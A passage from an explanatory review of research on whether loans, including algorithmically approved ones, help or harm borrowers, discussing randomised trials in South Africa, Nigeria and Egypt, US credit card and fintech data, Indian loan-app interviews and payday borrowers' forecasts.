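The table gives the differences before doubling. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from Karlan and Zinman's standard errors. The indices combine several survey answers and are expressed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

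| Outcome after 6 to 12 months | Difference if picked | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| In work | +10.8 points | +4.5 to +17.1 |
| No hunger in the household in the past 30 days | +5.8 points | +0.5 to +11.1 |
| Household above the poverty line | +7.4 points | −0.4 to +15.2 |
| Optimism, say in decisions and social standing | +0.17 SD | +0.08 to +0.27 |
| Physical health | +0.02 SD | −0.10 to +0.14 |
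| Mental health (depression and stress) | −0.15 SD | −0.31 to 0.00 |
| All outcomes combined | +0.07 SD | +0.01 to +0.13 |

Every applicant had a verified job at the start, and transport was one of the most common uses of loans. Karlan and Zinman think that the money helped people get to work after a setback such as a broken-down car. Their explanation is plausible, but the estimate looks too large. Doubling it gives 21 points, and about 76% of the applicants who weren't picked were in work, so almost every borrower would have had to keep a job. In the job histories from the same survey, the applicants who were picked were only 2.8 points less likely to have left a job, which would double to between five and six.

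The loans may also have made people more anxious. The evidence is thin, because a software fault meant that only about 250 people answered the questions on stress and depression. Fernald, Hamad and colleagues (2008) analysed these answers separately in *Small individual loans and mental health*. According to a summary in *Does poverty alleviation decrease depression symptoms in post-conflict settings?*, they found that access to credit raised perceived stress but had no overall effect on depressive symptoms, though it may have reduced them among men. Someone who keeps her job and eats better but worries more about money could reasonably consider the loan good or bad, depending on which outcomes matter most to her. An index that gives each outcome a fixed weight doesn't account for those priorities.

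Karlan and Zinman also looked for debt traps, in which borrowers keep taking new loans to pay off old ones until they default. They checked everyone's credit records one and two years later. Applicants who were picked were about seven percentage points more likely to have a credit score, and among applicants with scores, the two groups scored about the same. Widespread defaults would probably have shown up as lower scores. The check would miss a borrower who kept up her payments by going without other things.

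The experiment produced 172 loans that the officers had first refused. After staff costs, the lender made an estimated 201 rand (about $32) on each, compared with 284 rand on its ordinary loans to new customers. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the extra loans in full and 76.4% of the ordinary ones. Among applicants with low credit scores, the lender made more on the extra loans than on the ordinary ones, 197 rand against 147, though chance could easily explain that difference. The officers' judgement doesn't seem to have added much for these applicants.

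The lender could profit even though more than a quarter of its borrowers failed to repay in full, because it collected about 1.26 rand for every rand it lent. If those who repaid in full paid about 1.47 rand per rand borrowed, as the standard terms required, the others must have paid about 0.74 on average, or two of the four instalments. On those figures, the lender would cover its costs even if only 45% of borrowers repaid in full. In the earlier numerical example, this kind of lender could make money on loans that hurt the borrower. Yet the marginal borrowers in the experiment seem to have gained on average.

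The results do not extend to everyone the lender refused. The officers approved 172 of the applicants the software had picked and turned down the other 153, so the repayment rate covers only the applicants they trusted more. That may partly explain why these borrowers did so much better than the ones Monedo approved at random in Spain, 66% of whom went bad. It is unknown how well the 705 clear refusals would have repaid.

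### Small digital loans in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial is closer to present-day algorithmic lending. Customers applied through a smartphone app, and the lender scored them from data on their phones. Loans usually ran for 28 days at 15% to 22% a month. The lender charged no late fee, but customers who defaulted could not borrow again. Those who repaid could gradually borrow more.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) reported the trial in a working paper, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, and published it as *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025). Their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2020) explains that the lender was already approving a random 4% of its customers, whatever their scores, to test its scoring algorithm. The researchers had it add a comparison group of another 4%, who would get loans only if they passed the usual threshold, and then interviewed people from both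 groups by phone. A lender that already approves people at random to improve its forecasts can therefore also learn about welfare by adding only a comparison group and a survey.

The trial enrolled 46,937 new applicants, and the final sample had 1,618. Automatic approval should matter only to people below the threshold, since those above it could get a loan in either group. Below the threshold, automatically approved applicants borrowed about $30 more over roughly three months than those in the other group and relied less on friends and family. Their subjective well-being was 0.28 SD higher on an index that gives equal weight to life satisfaction and a standard nine-question depression test. Most of the improvement was in the depression score. Above the threshold, automatic approval made almost no difference to well-being, which is consistent with the loans causing the effect.

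Approved customers in both groups also received a random limit on their first loan, between 1,000 and 13,000 naira (about $3 to $36). A higher limit led them to borrow more but had no clear effect on well-being. Neither automatic approval nor a higher limit had a significant effect on income, spending, financial health, resilience to setbacks or women's economic empowerment. Björkegren and colleagues can rule out large effects on these outcomes, but not modest ones.

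The well-being result is surprisingly large. Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash transfers improved mental health by about 0.10 SD on average. Those transfers were worth about eleven times as much as the extra borrowing in this trial, after adjusting for local prices, and did not have to be repaid. A small sum may help a lot if it arrives when someone needs it, and people may also feel better knowing that they can borrow again. But the 95% range is about 0.07 to 0.49, and a figure near the bottom is more plausible. This was also the only one of the trial's five main welfare indices with a significant result. Its p-value is 0.008, or 0.04 after a strict correction for testing five indices.

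The survey's timing could also have made the loans look more beneficial than they were. Customers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received, so many had benefited from the money but not yet felt the strain of repaying it. Karlan and Zinman's survey took place after the marginal loans had fallen due, which might help explain why mental health moved in the opposite direction in their trial. Another possible reason is that the South African lender pursued late payers with phone calls, court summonses and deductions from wages. Comparing two trials can't separate these explanations.

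The two groups in the final sample may also not have been alike. The researchers dropped people who had no credit score, often because they had never opened the app. This removed 288 of the 922 people interviewed in the automatic group and 151 of the 1,135 in the standard group. An engineering error had put some people into the standard group later in the enrolment process, which may explain the difference. If so, dropping people without scores made the groups more alike. The remaining groups matched well on age, sex, education and other recorded traits, but nobody had measured their well-being before the loans.

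### A credit score that includes welfare

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023), a workshop paper, used this trial to build the weighted lending rule that Rolf and colleagues had proposed, in which α is the weight on welfare. Here, welfare is the index of subjective well-being, and profit is the total a customer repaid minus the total borrowed.

Both predictions depend on a single fact about the applicant, the ordinary credit score. The paper uses generalised random forests, which grow many decision trees (1,000 for each prediction) that sort customers into groups with similar scores. To predict profit at a given score, the forest averages the profits on customers who often fall into the same groups as that score. It can't do this for welfare, because nobody observes how much an individual customer gained. It has to compare customers with similar scores who did and didn't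 get approved:

E[y − f(x)d − c(x) | x] = 0

Here x is the credit score, y is well-being after about three months, and d is 1 for an approved customer and 0 for a refused one. Average well-being without a loan is c(x), and the loan's average effect is f(x). If the equation holds for approved and refused customers separately, f(x) is the difference between their average well-being at score x.

Predicted profit rose with the credit score, but predicted welfare gains were clearly positive only for applicants with the lowest scores. The applicants whom the lender most wanted to refuse therefore seemed to gain the most, whereas in most of the models in earlier sections the safest borrowers did. At the profit-maximising end of the frontier, average predicted welfare was below zero. From there, giving up 0.1% of profit raised average welfare by an estimated 11%, and giving up 1% raised it by about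 61%. Raising α, the weight on welfare, from 0.1 to 0.5 cut profit by 27% and raised welfare by almost 300%.

As in the five-band example, the first steps towards welfare cost the lender least, because it would lose almost nothing on customers just below a profit-maximising cut-off. Suppose the first of them would cost the lender 1, the next 2, and so on. Approving ten would cost 55, and approving a hundred would cost 5,050. If each customer gains the same amount from a loan, approving ten provides a tenth of the benefit of approving a hundred, for about a hundredth of the cost. Lenders in quite different markets could therefore probably do some good at little expense, whatever the exact figures.

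The exact figures are not very reliable. A percentage gain means little when the starting value is close to zero, and even less when it is negative. If average welfare started at −0.05 SD, an improvement of 61% would bring it to about −0.02, and customers would still be worse off on average. The profit figures leave out fixed costs, which matter for loans this small. A customer who repays exactly the sum borrowed appears to cost the lender nothing. If serving each such customer cost 200 naira in work and data charges, approving 1,000 of them would cost 200,000 naira.

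A more basic problem with the negative welfare estimate at the profit-maximising end is that it mainly concerns customers with high scores. The trial has no proper comparison for them, because people above the threshold could get loans in both groups. An estimate based on the lottery will therefore be close to zero for these customers whether the loans help them a lot or harm them. So the result is not evidence that the lender's profitable loans hurt people. The lack of a comparison also casts doubt on the finding that risky applicants gain more than safe ones, since the trial properly tested only the risky applicants' gains.

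Both axes of the frontier also show predicted rather than measured outcomes. The paper acknowledges that prediction errors may have distorted the frontier and that the data cover one lender for about three months. The choice of welfare measure matters too, because the trial found no significant effect on income, and a score built on income would have had little basis for ranking people. A lender could test the new score directly by using it for a random half of its applicants and the old one for the rest, then comparing profit and well-being a year or two later.

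### Profit and access in three countries

Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026), in *Profits and Social Impacts*, analyzed trials in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia that approved loans at random. They estimated the effect of using machine learning to select the most profitable applicants. At two of the three lenders, this selection would have raised the average profit margin on loans by 7 to 9 percentage points. It would also have excluded more women and more people from poorer households.

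Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance, summarizes the study in *Profits and social impacts*. All three trials involved applicants near the lender's approval threshold. A model predicted the profit on each loan, and the simulated lender approved only the most profitable third. In a second simulation, it approved the most profitable third within each fifth of the income distribution, which kept the mix of richer and poorer borrowers roughly the same.

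| | Gain in profit margin, no restriction | Gain with the income mix held steady | Estimated effect of unrestricted targeting on borrowers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.4 points | 3.6 points | +18% (standard error 31) |
| Philippines | 8.6 points | 5.5 points | +47% (standard error 37) |
| All three countries | 4.8 points | 2.5 points | not given |

In Bosnia, the model could not reliably identify the profitable applicants. Across the three countries, keeping the income mix the same reduced the lenders' gain by about half.

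A higher margin does not necessarily mean a higher total profit. If three loans of equal size earn 30, 20 and 10, making only the best one raises the average from 20 to 30 but cuts the total from 60 to 30. A lender would want to do this only if it lacked the money or staff to make all three. Karlan and Zinman's lender had plenty of money and expected to profit on its marginal loans, so a lender like it might well approve more than a third of such applicants, which would exclude fewer women and fewer poor people than in the simulation.

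The income estimates are too imprecise to show whether the loans raised or lowered income. The 95% range for South Africa runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 79%, and the range for the Philippines runs from a fall of about 26% to a rise of about 120%. The South African estimate was an 18% rise, and if it stayed the same, the trial would have needed about eleven times as many people to distinguish it from zero. Profit is much easier to predict, because the lender can check its forecasts against its accounts. Altiorem's summary warns that lenders will probably get better at finding profitable customers faster than anyone gets better at finding customers who benefit.

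Athey and colleagues found a conflict between profit and access, meaning who gets loans, but this does not necessarily mean that profit conflicts with benefit. Suppose a lender moves a loan from a poor woman who would gain 5 from it to a richer man who would gain 20. Access becomes more unequal, but total benefit rises. If the loan would have left her worse off by 10, losing it helps her. But if she would have gained 40 because the loan would have kept her in work, the decision makes access more unequal and also lowers total benefit. The lender's approval rates are the same in all three cases.

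Karlan and Zinman's results don't show which case is typical. On their combined index, the estimated effect of being picked was 0.03 SD for women and 0.09 for men, and 0.07 for poorer applicants and 0.05 for richer ones. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. If the estimates were exact, women would lose less than men from being excluded, and poorer applicants would lose slightly more than richer ones.

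Access to loans can still matter apart from its measured benefit. Applicants may want an equal chance of a loan and the right to decide for themselves whether to take it. In South Africa, a loan also gave some borrowers their first credit score. People can argue for equal access on these grounds without showing that the average loan raises income, though they would need to show this to argue that wider access reduces poverty.

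### Trials that found harm

None of the trials above that approved loans at random found clear harm to borrowers on average, although the South African estimate for mental health comes close. Evidence of large gains is also scarce. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reviewed seven studies of microcredit (small loans to poor people, mostly for business). None of the seven found a significant average effect on household income.

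Averages like these could mean that the loans did little for anyone, or that gains and losses cancelled out. Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues studied loans in Bosnia to applicants the lender would normally have rejected (*Microfinance at the margin*). The loans helped people start and expand small businesses. But better-educated households that already had a business ran down their savings, presumably to top up a loan too small for the expansion they wanted. That may be a sensible investment, but it leaves a household with less to fall back on if the business fails.

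The clearest evidence of harm comes from Egypt, where Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2021) tested much larger business loans. The average effect was small. A machine-learning model used psychometric data collected before the loans, including measures of how the owners think, to sort the owners by how much they were likely to gain. Profits rose substantially among those predicted to do best and fell among those predicted to do worst. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes experiments in innovation and business policy, the bottom quarter lost about as much as the top quarter gained. Owners in the bottom quarter also cut their wage bills and reported worse mental health.

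This trial tested the size of loans rather than approval, and a model fitted to one lender's customers may not work elsewhere. But it gives better evidence than the Nigerian score that ranking people by profit can differ from ranking them by benefit, because it compared larger and smaller loans for both strong and weak prospects. Loan officers expected the owners who gained most to default more often than others, so a lender that followed their advice would have kept large loans from the people who could use them best. The larger loans were profitable overall, so the lender could not have told from its total profit that they were hurting a quarter of the owners.

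## What lenders' own records show

Randomised trials of lending are rare, and most involve no more than a few thousand people. Ordinary lending records cover millions and show what lenders offer, whom they approve and what they earn. Researchers can learn about cause and effect from these records only by finding similar people whom a lender treated differently.

### Credit limits and the people who use them

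Banks often set credit card limits in steps. At one bank, customers with a score of 714 on FICO, the most widely used credit score in the US, received an average limit of about $2,900, and those with 715 received about $5,600. A lender can learn almost nothing about a person from a one-point difference, so customers just below a step are a good comparison for those just above it.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2018), in *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?*, found 743 such steps in the records of the eight largest US banks. Between 2008 and 2013, these banks issued 8.5 million cards to people within 50 points of a step. The average step raised the limit by $1,472, while interest rates and borrowers' credit histories did not jump at the same scores. The effect of an extra dollar of credit is therefore

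effect on borrowing = jump in borrowing at the step / jump in the limit at the step

Agarwal and colleagues also used a model to infer which customers' credit limits banks raise when the banks' own funding becomes cheaper. They could not observe this directly because US banks' funding costs fell sharply in the 2008 crisis, when much else was changing too. In the model, a bank raises each customer's limit until the last dollar adds nothing to its profit.

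| | Scores up to 660 | Scores above 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit on a new card | $2,561 | $6,941 |
| Rise in total card borrowing per extra dollar of limit | 59 cents | about zero |
| Bank's average profit per card after three years | $281 | $59 |
| Estimated rise in the limit if funding costs fall by one percentage point | $253 | $1,224 |

If funding costs fell by one percentage point, a typical low-score customer would get $253 more credit and borrow about $149 of it. A high-score customer would get $1,224 more and owe no more in total, though she might move some debt from her other cards. Banks would thus give most of the new credit to people who would not increase their total borrowing.

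The low-score customers are also the most profitable on average, but banks don't lend them more because the profit on each additional dollar falls quickly. A higher limit may attract heavier borrowing from the people most likely to default, or the extra debt may itself cause defaults. An outsider who looked only at average profits would therefore overestimate what the bank could earn by lending these customers more.

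These figures measure profit and access. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not assess whether the extra borrowing improves welfare. A customer who uses 59 cents of every new dollar may have needed the money badly. She may also be borrowing more than she can repay because she thinks too little about repayment, which is one explanation they mention. Within three years, about 15% of the low-score accounts had been at least 60 days late, compared with 5% of the high-score ones. If extra debt causes some of those late payments, a tight limit protects the customer as well as the bank.

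### Fees on the back page

Card companies can vary other terms besides credit limits. In *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, Ru and Schoar (2020) examined more than 1.3 million card offers that companies mailed to US households between 1999 and 2016. The offers came from a market research firm, rather than the companies' files, which paid about 4,000 households a month to hand over every offer they received. Most of the analysis stops at 2007, before the financial crisis and a 2009 law on credit cards.

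Software recorded each letter's terms, the page they were on and the size of the type. Every cash-back programme was on the front page, but only 6% of offers mentioned the late fee there, and those fees tended to be lower than the ones on the back.

Ru and Schoar then compared the offers that households with different levels of education received, after adjusting for income, age and other characteristics. People with graduate degrees were offered late fees about 65 cents lower than people who had not finished high school (the average was $33) and fees for exceeding the credit limit about $1.18 lower (the average was $30). They were also about five percentage points less likely to be offered a low introductory rate and 2.6 points more likely to see the late fee on the front page. Less-educated households more often received an offer that was worse in every respect than another offer from the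 same bank at the same time.

The theory of contracts for impatient borrowers predicts cards that are cheap at first and expensive later. But someone short of cash could sensibly choose such a card, knowing what it costs. Ru and Schoar reply that a company selling delayed payment to informed customers would advertise the terms clearly. They also found that, among households with the same level of education, richer ones were offered higher late fees, which would be strange if these fees were aimed at people short of cash.

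This is good evidence that companies hide charges, fairly good evidence that they hide them more from less-educated people, and weaker evidence of serious harm. Someone who paid late three times a year would lose only about $2 a year from the difference in late fees, and the letters do not record who accepted an offer or what they then paid. Total fees can be much larger than the difference between groups. Ru and Schoar cite an earlier study in which card customers paid about $14 a month in fees on top of interest, though these fees fell by about three-quarters over four years as customers learned to avoid them.

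Several US states raised unemployment benefits at different times, which made people who lost their jobs less likely to default. After a state raised benefits, the share of offers with a low introductory rate rose by 18.9% and late fees rose by 2.7%, relative to other states. Companies also moved late fees and penalty interest rates to the back pages and printed them in smaller type. The changes were larger for less-educated households.

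Ru and Schoar explain this as a trade-off. Hidden charges attract people who misjudge what credit will cost them, but some of those people will be unable to pay. A company that expects to bear the losses limits these charges, and it can use them more aggressively once the state covers part of the risk. This fits the numerical example in the first section, where a lender that recovered most of its loss from defaulters made harmful loans. Lenders' fear of default seems to protect customers from some bad offers, and a policy meant to help the unemployed can weaken that protection.

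### Credit from a shop

An online shop that also lends has a second reason to raise credit limits, because it profits from what its customers buy. *Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning* (Leung, Li and Wu, 2025) studies 10,220 customers of a large Chinese e-commerce platform in 2019. The platform gives each customer a personal limit, about 8,000 yuan on average, and charges no interest for the first month.

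Leung and colleagues estimated how credit affects the whole range of each customer's order values, whereas most earlier studies estimated its effect on average spending. They compared the orders that customers with high and low limits made in the second half of the year, adjusting for differences in their characteristics and first-half behaviour. Customers with more credit mainly bought more expensive things. As the limit rose from zero to 20,000, the value of an order at the 90th percentile (larger than nine-tenths of a customer's orders) rose from 375 to 898, or 139%, while the value at the 10th percentile rose from 28 to 37, or 32%.

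The estimate is less trustworthy than one based on steps in a credit limit. It assumes that, among customers with the same recorded characteristics, the platform sets limits for reasons unrelated to how much they will spend. But the platform sets limits from income and past behaviour, and may have information that the researchers lack. If it raises limits for people who are about to buy a refrigerator, the purchase will look like an effect of the higher limit. Limits at the two ends of the range are also unusual, since half of all customers had limits between about 6,200 and 9,800.

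The study measures spending, which is good for the platform but may be good or bad for the customer. Leung and colleagues suggest that platforms recommend more expensive products to customers whose limits they raise. A customer who has wanted a washing machine for months might welcome that, while another might buy a better phone than she needs and be short of money the next month. Both purchases appear in the data the same way, as large orders.

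### Staff who are judged on something else

Loan examiners, the employees who decide on applications, may have different aims from the lender. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, found that biased approvals reflected the examiners' short-term incentives rather than the lender's long-run profit. They also tested a decision rule trained on profit.

Suppose an examiner's bonus depends on the profit from a customer's first loan. One applicant would bring in a profit of 10 on that loan and never return. Another would bring in 5 at first and 20 more on later loans. An examiner who can approve only one will choose the first, although the second is worth two and a half times as much to the firm. If one group of applicants contains more people like the second, examiners will refuse its members too often, even if they aren't prejudiced against it.

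A rule trained on long-run profit would pick the second applicant. Here a manager's choice of a poor proxy reduces both the firm's profit and the group's access to credit. The conflict Dobbie and colleagues describe is therefore partly inside the firm, which has its own reasons to fix it. Their evidence concerns profit and access, and doesn't establish that the returning customers were better off.

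### Who gains from a more flexible model

A lender can also change who gets credit, and at what price, by improving its predictions. Many lenders use logistic regression, a simple model that adds up the contribution of each fact about an applicant. A more flexible model can also capture how these facts interact, such as when a large debt matters a great deal for an applicant with an unsteady income but hardly at all for one with a steady income.

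In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared a simple model of default risk with a more flexible one, using data on about 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. The flexible model predicted a lower risk than the simple one for about 65% of White and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The difference came mostly from the model's flexibility, and much less from any ability to infer a borrower's race from other facts.

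A model can divide borrowers in this way without raising their average predicted risk. Suppose the simple model gives 100 borrowers a 10% risk of default. A flexible model might put 60 of them at 5% and the other 40 at 17.5%, which still averages 10%. The 60 will probably get cheaper loans, and the 40 will pay more or be turned down. If the flexible model splits another 100 such borrowers into 50 at 5% and 50 at 15%, their average is also unchanged, but only 50 would probably get cheaper loans.

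Fuster and colleagues also estimated that if competing lenders adopted the new technology, interest rates would fall more for groups that already paid less, but some disadvantaged borrowers would get a mortgage for the first time. These effects on prices and access don't measure borrowers' welfare. A family whose predicted risk rises from 10% to 17.5% loses a cheap mortgage, but it may also avoid foreclosure if the new prediction is right.

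### Profit as a test for discrimination

A lender that never asks about race or sex can still misjudge one group's risk. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025), Coots, Nyarko and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 79,251 three-year loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019. Software decided every approval and price.

Coots and colleagues compared profits across groups rather than default rates, because default rates can differ even when a lender applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If approved applicants average a 2% risk in one group and an 8% risk in another, the groups' default rates will differ. A lender that predicts risk correctly and faces competition should charge riskier people just enough extra to earn the same return on everyone. If it earns more on one group, it has probably charged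 that group too much for its risk.

Profit here means the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate the lender effectively earned after defaults. The platform earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

Differences in risk don't seem to explain this pattern. A cautious lender wants a higher return on risky loans, so it might earn less from a safer group, but men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, and the platform had set some of its highest target returns for them. The differences also don't seem to come from these borrowers being better at shopping around, since Coots and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

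That leaves errors in the platform's predictions. The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same data. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's prices were consistent with the same errors, since among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

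A model that used each applicant's race and sex would correct these errors. It would also lower Black applicants' approval rate by an estimated three percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 points. US law forbids lenders to use such a model.

Fairness rules look better when a lender underestimates how many people in a disadvantaged group would repay. This platform underestimated repayment by women but overestimated it by Black borrowers, so an auditor cannot assume that the error always goes in one direction. The result comes from a single lender, and the platform had to infer race from surnames and addresses and sex from first names. The test can also miss discrimination, because a lender that refused half its minority applicants at random and treated the rest like everyone else would still earn equal returns on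 every group.

### Why equal profits would not mean equal benefit

If the platform had earned the same return on every group, it would have passed the test, but we still wouldn't know whether any of its borrowers had gained. The two sets of loan terms in the first section show why. When a default costs the lender the full 100, a borrower with a 0.90 chance of repaying brings the lender an expected profit of 8 and can expect to gain 21 herself. When the lender collects 70 from each defaulter, a borrower with a 0.76 chance of repaying also brings an expected profit of 8, but she can expect to lose 8.4. If one group consisted of borrowers like the first and another of borrowers like the second, the lender would earn the same return on both, but its loans would help the first group and hurt the second.

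Unequal profits are no better a guide to applicants' welfare. Coots and colleagues say that Black borrowers benefited from relatively favourable decisions, and that is true of price, since they paid less than their risk would have justified. But the same error also led the platform to approve some people who were more likely to default than it believed. Those who did default might have been better off if they had been refused.

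### When investors and borrowers both seem to gain

Better prediction can also favour people lenders usually avoid. Prosper, a US website, let individual investors fund other people's loans through an auction. In *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020), Fu, Huang and Singh used Prosper's records from March 2007 to October 2008, when borrowers posted 247,443 requests and investors funded about 8% of them. They trained a model on 60% of the funded loans whose outcomes they could trace and tested it on the other 7,812.

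The investors never stated how risky they thought each loan was, so Fu and colleagues inferred it from the interest rate, assuming that investors charged more where they saw more risk. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model rated the defaulter as riskier 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the investors' interest rates.

Fu and colleagues then imagined an investor with a fixed budget who buys the safest loans first, as ranked by either the model or the crowd. The loans picked using the model earned a higher annual return than the crowd's picks at every budget, by up to 4.81 percentage points. Investors had plenty of room to improve, since nearly a third of the loans defaulted and the test loans as a whole lost about 7% of the money invested, after allowing for the time investors waited to be repaid.

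The model also chose more borrowers with few alternatives. Except in the smallest portfolios, its borrowers had lower credit scores and shorter credit histories than the crowd's, and fewer owned a home. Fu and colleagues think investors relied too heavily on these traditional signs of safety. People with excellent scores can usually borrow from a bank, so those who came to Prosper may have been riskier than they looked.

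The auction made matters worse because bidding began at the highest rate the borrower would accept and could only go down. If one investor overestimated the risk, another could offer a lower rate, but an investor who thought the rate was already too low could not raise it. This helps explain why the crowd did worst on the riskiest loans.

Profit and access agree here, but more narrowly than it first appears. The model chose only among loans that the crowd had already funded, because nobody knows how the roughly 227,000 unfunded requests would have turned out. No refused applicant got a loan in the comparison, and with a fixed budget every loan to someone with a low score replaced a loan to someone else. Fu and colleagues found a different mix of borrowers, from which they infer that a lender using the model would widen access to loans.

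Borrowers' interest rates also stayed as they were. The crowd's ranking came from those rates, so a borrower whom the model rated much safer than the crowd did was paying a high rate for her risk. Part of the investors' extra return came from finding people whom the crowd had overcharged. If competing lenders used the model to set rates, more of that gain would go to the borrowers.

In the trials that Athey and colleagues analysed, selecting the most profitable applicants excluded more women and poorer people. Fu and colleagues' result may differ because the two studies used different baselines. Athey and colleagues compared a model that selected for profit with random approval, whereas Fu and colleagues compared their model with investors who already favoured people with good credit scores. A model may therefore widen access when it replaces biased judgements about risk, but narrow it when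 it replaces random approval.

### What would have to be added

A lender records payments, balances and fees. It rarely learns whether a borrower kept her job, missed the rent or borrowed from her sister to make the last instalment. Credit bureau files also show what she owes other lenders, but not her health or how much she worries. Agarwal and colleagues used these files to find that high-score customers were only moving debt between cards.

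Researchers could learn more fairly cheaply by matching people just above and below each step in credit limits to records of wages, evictions and bankruptcies. They could then estimate how an extra $1,472 of credit affected those people. With millions of cards, they might detect even a small effect. The estimate would apply only to people who already had a card, mostly those with scores between 630 and 785, so researchers would learn little about applicants whom the banks refused. The records also would not show whether borrowers were glad, looking back, that the bank had raised their limits.

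## What borrowers say, predict and choose

A lender's records rarely show whether a loan left the borrower better off. Many economists treat her decision to take the loan as evidence that it did, because she knew her own circumstances and preferred the loan to going without. That inference is weaker if she misunderstood the terms or misjudged how repayment would go. Researchers have examined both possibilities by interviewing borrowers and by comparing their predictions with what they later did.

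### Borrowers who felt indebted to an app

Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, interviewed 29 people in India who had used instant-loan apps. These apps often lend between 500 and 100,000 rupees (about $7 to $1,500) and use machine learning to score applicants, partly on data from their phones. The researchers recruited participants through a research agency and through referrals from earlier participants. All had low or middle incomes and had lost a significant part of their earnings in the pandemic. Each received 1,500 rupees for an interview by phone or video.

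Many participants were grateful to the apps, often for good reasons. Banks had asked them for guarantors and for documents they did not have. One woman who asked relatives for help with school fees was told to move her child to a free government school. A local moneylender had charged another participant 500 rupees for a month's loan of 2,000 and harassed him for the money. An app then gave him three months to repay and charged 300. Several participants compared the apps to a friend who helps in a crisis.

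Participants felt they owed the platforms a good deal in return. Several said they had clicked "I agree" without trying to understand the terms, which could include home visits and legal action over very small debts. Participants also gave the apps access to their contacts, photos and locations, and some thought only a person who meant to cheat would object. One woman compared sharing this data to pledging gold for a loan. The platforms often deducted fees of 20% to 25% before paying out the loan. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rupees might receive 750 and owe 1,000, so the fees alone would cost a third of the cash received.

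Some apps raised credit limits like levels in a game, and one participant ended up owing money to four of them. Lenders harassed people over debts as small as 2,000 rupees. One lender sent a participant's photo and details to friends and relatives. The participant lost friends and a job, and attempted suicide.

Even so, few participants criticised the platforms. They regarded default as cheating, and many blamed themselves for what had gone wrong or were too ashamed to talk about it. When an app refused one woman without explanation, she assumed she had made a typing mistake, and applicants who blame themselves for a refusal won't complain about it.

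Twenty-nine interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and several people took part because they wanted to thank the lenders. The interviews also don't show how the participants would have fared without the loans, though the man who escaped the moneylender probably gained. Still, a platform that judged its effect on borrowers by counting complaints would miss much of the harm that Ramesh and colleagues describe.

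### How well payday borrowers predict themselves

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's credit model, naive borrowers lose because they expect to repay early and then don't. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested whether American payday borrowers make this mistake. A payday loan is due on the borrower's next payday and typically costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 391% a year. At the participating lender, 80% of loans were followed by another within eight weeks.

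Between January and March 2019, customers at 41 of the lender's stores in Indiana answered a survey on an iPad. Of the 13,191 people who took out loans on survey days, 1,205 gave valid answers. Their average loan was $373 and their average income was about $34,000 a year. They estimated their chance of taking another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. Allcott and colleagues checked these estimates against a state database that every payday lender must report to.

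On average, borrowers forecast a 70% chance that they would borrow again. In the control group, which received no reward for staying out of debt, 74% did. People who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, roughly a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were right on average.

Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 103 academics, regulators and other experts before releasing the results. They told the experts that about 70% of borrowers would borrow again and asked what the borrowers had predicted. The experts guessed 40% on average, an error far larger than the one borrowers made in predicting their own borrowing.

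Borrowers' predictions can be accurate on average even when individual borrowers are wrong. If everyone's true chance is 70%, and half say 50% while the other half say 90%, the average is exactly right but half the borrowers are too optimistic. It is also unclear whether experience teaches people to predict better, because Allcott and colleagues compared borrowers with different histories instead of following the same people over time. The pattern did remain after they adjusted for income, credit score and loan size.

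The novices' mistake could be expensive. Suppose a borrower thinks she has a 50% chance of needing another loan each time one falls due, when the true chance is 70%. She expects to take two loans in all but will take 3.3 on average. With a $15 fee per loan, she will pay an average of $50 rather than the $30 she expects.

### What they would pay to stop

A borrower can foresee that she will borrow again and still wish she wouldn't. To measure this wish, Allcott and colleagues offered people $100, payable about 12 weeks later, if they took no payday loan for eight weeks. Participants chose between this offer and various sums of guaranteed money. A computer gave 2% of them one of the options they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Another 44% received the no-borrowing offer, and the other 54% were the control group.

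On average, participants thought the offer would cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. For someone who is content with her future decisions, the offer amounts to a gift of $100 plus a $100 charge for borrowing again. Half the time she would borrow anyway and pay the charge. In another 20% of cases the charge would stop her from borrowing, and the loan she gave up would have been worth between $0 and $100 to her, or about $50 on average. The charge therefore costs her 0.5 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $60, which leaves the offer worth $40.

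Participants valued the reward for avoiding payday debt at $52 on average, $12 more than the $40 they could expect to earn given their own predictions of their borrowing. This suggests that they wanted to borrow less in future than they expected to. The $12 probably understates that wish, because participants disliked risk and valued a coin toss for $100 at only $42. If they had no wish to change, they should have valued the uncertain reward at less than $40. Asked directly, 54% said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10% said "not at all".

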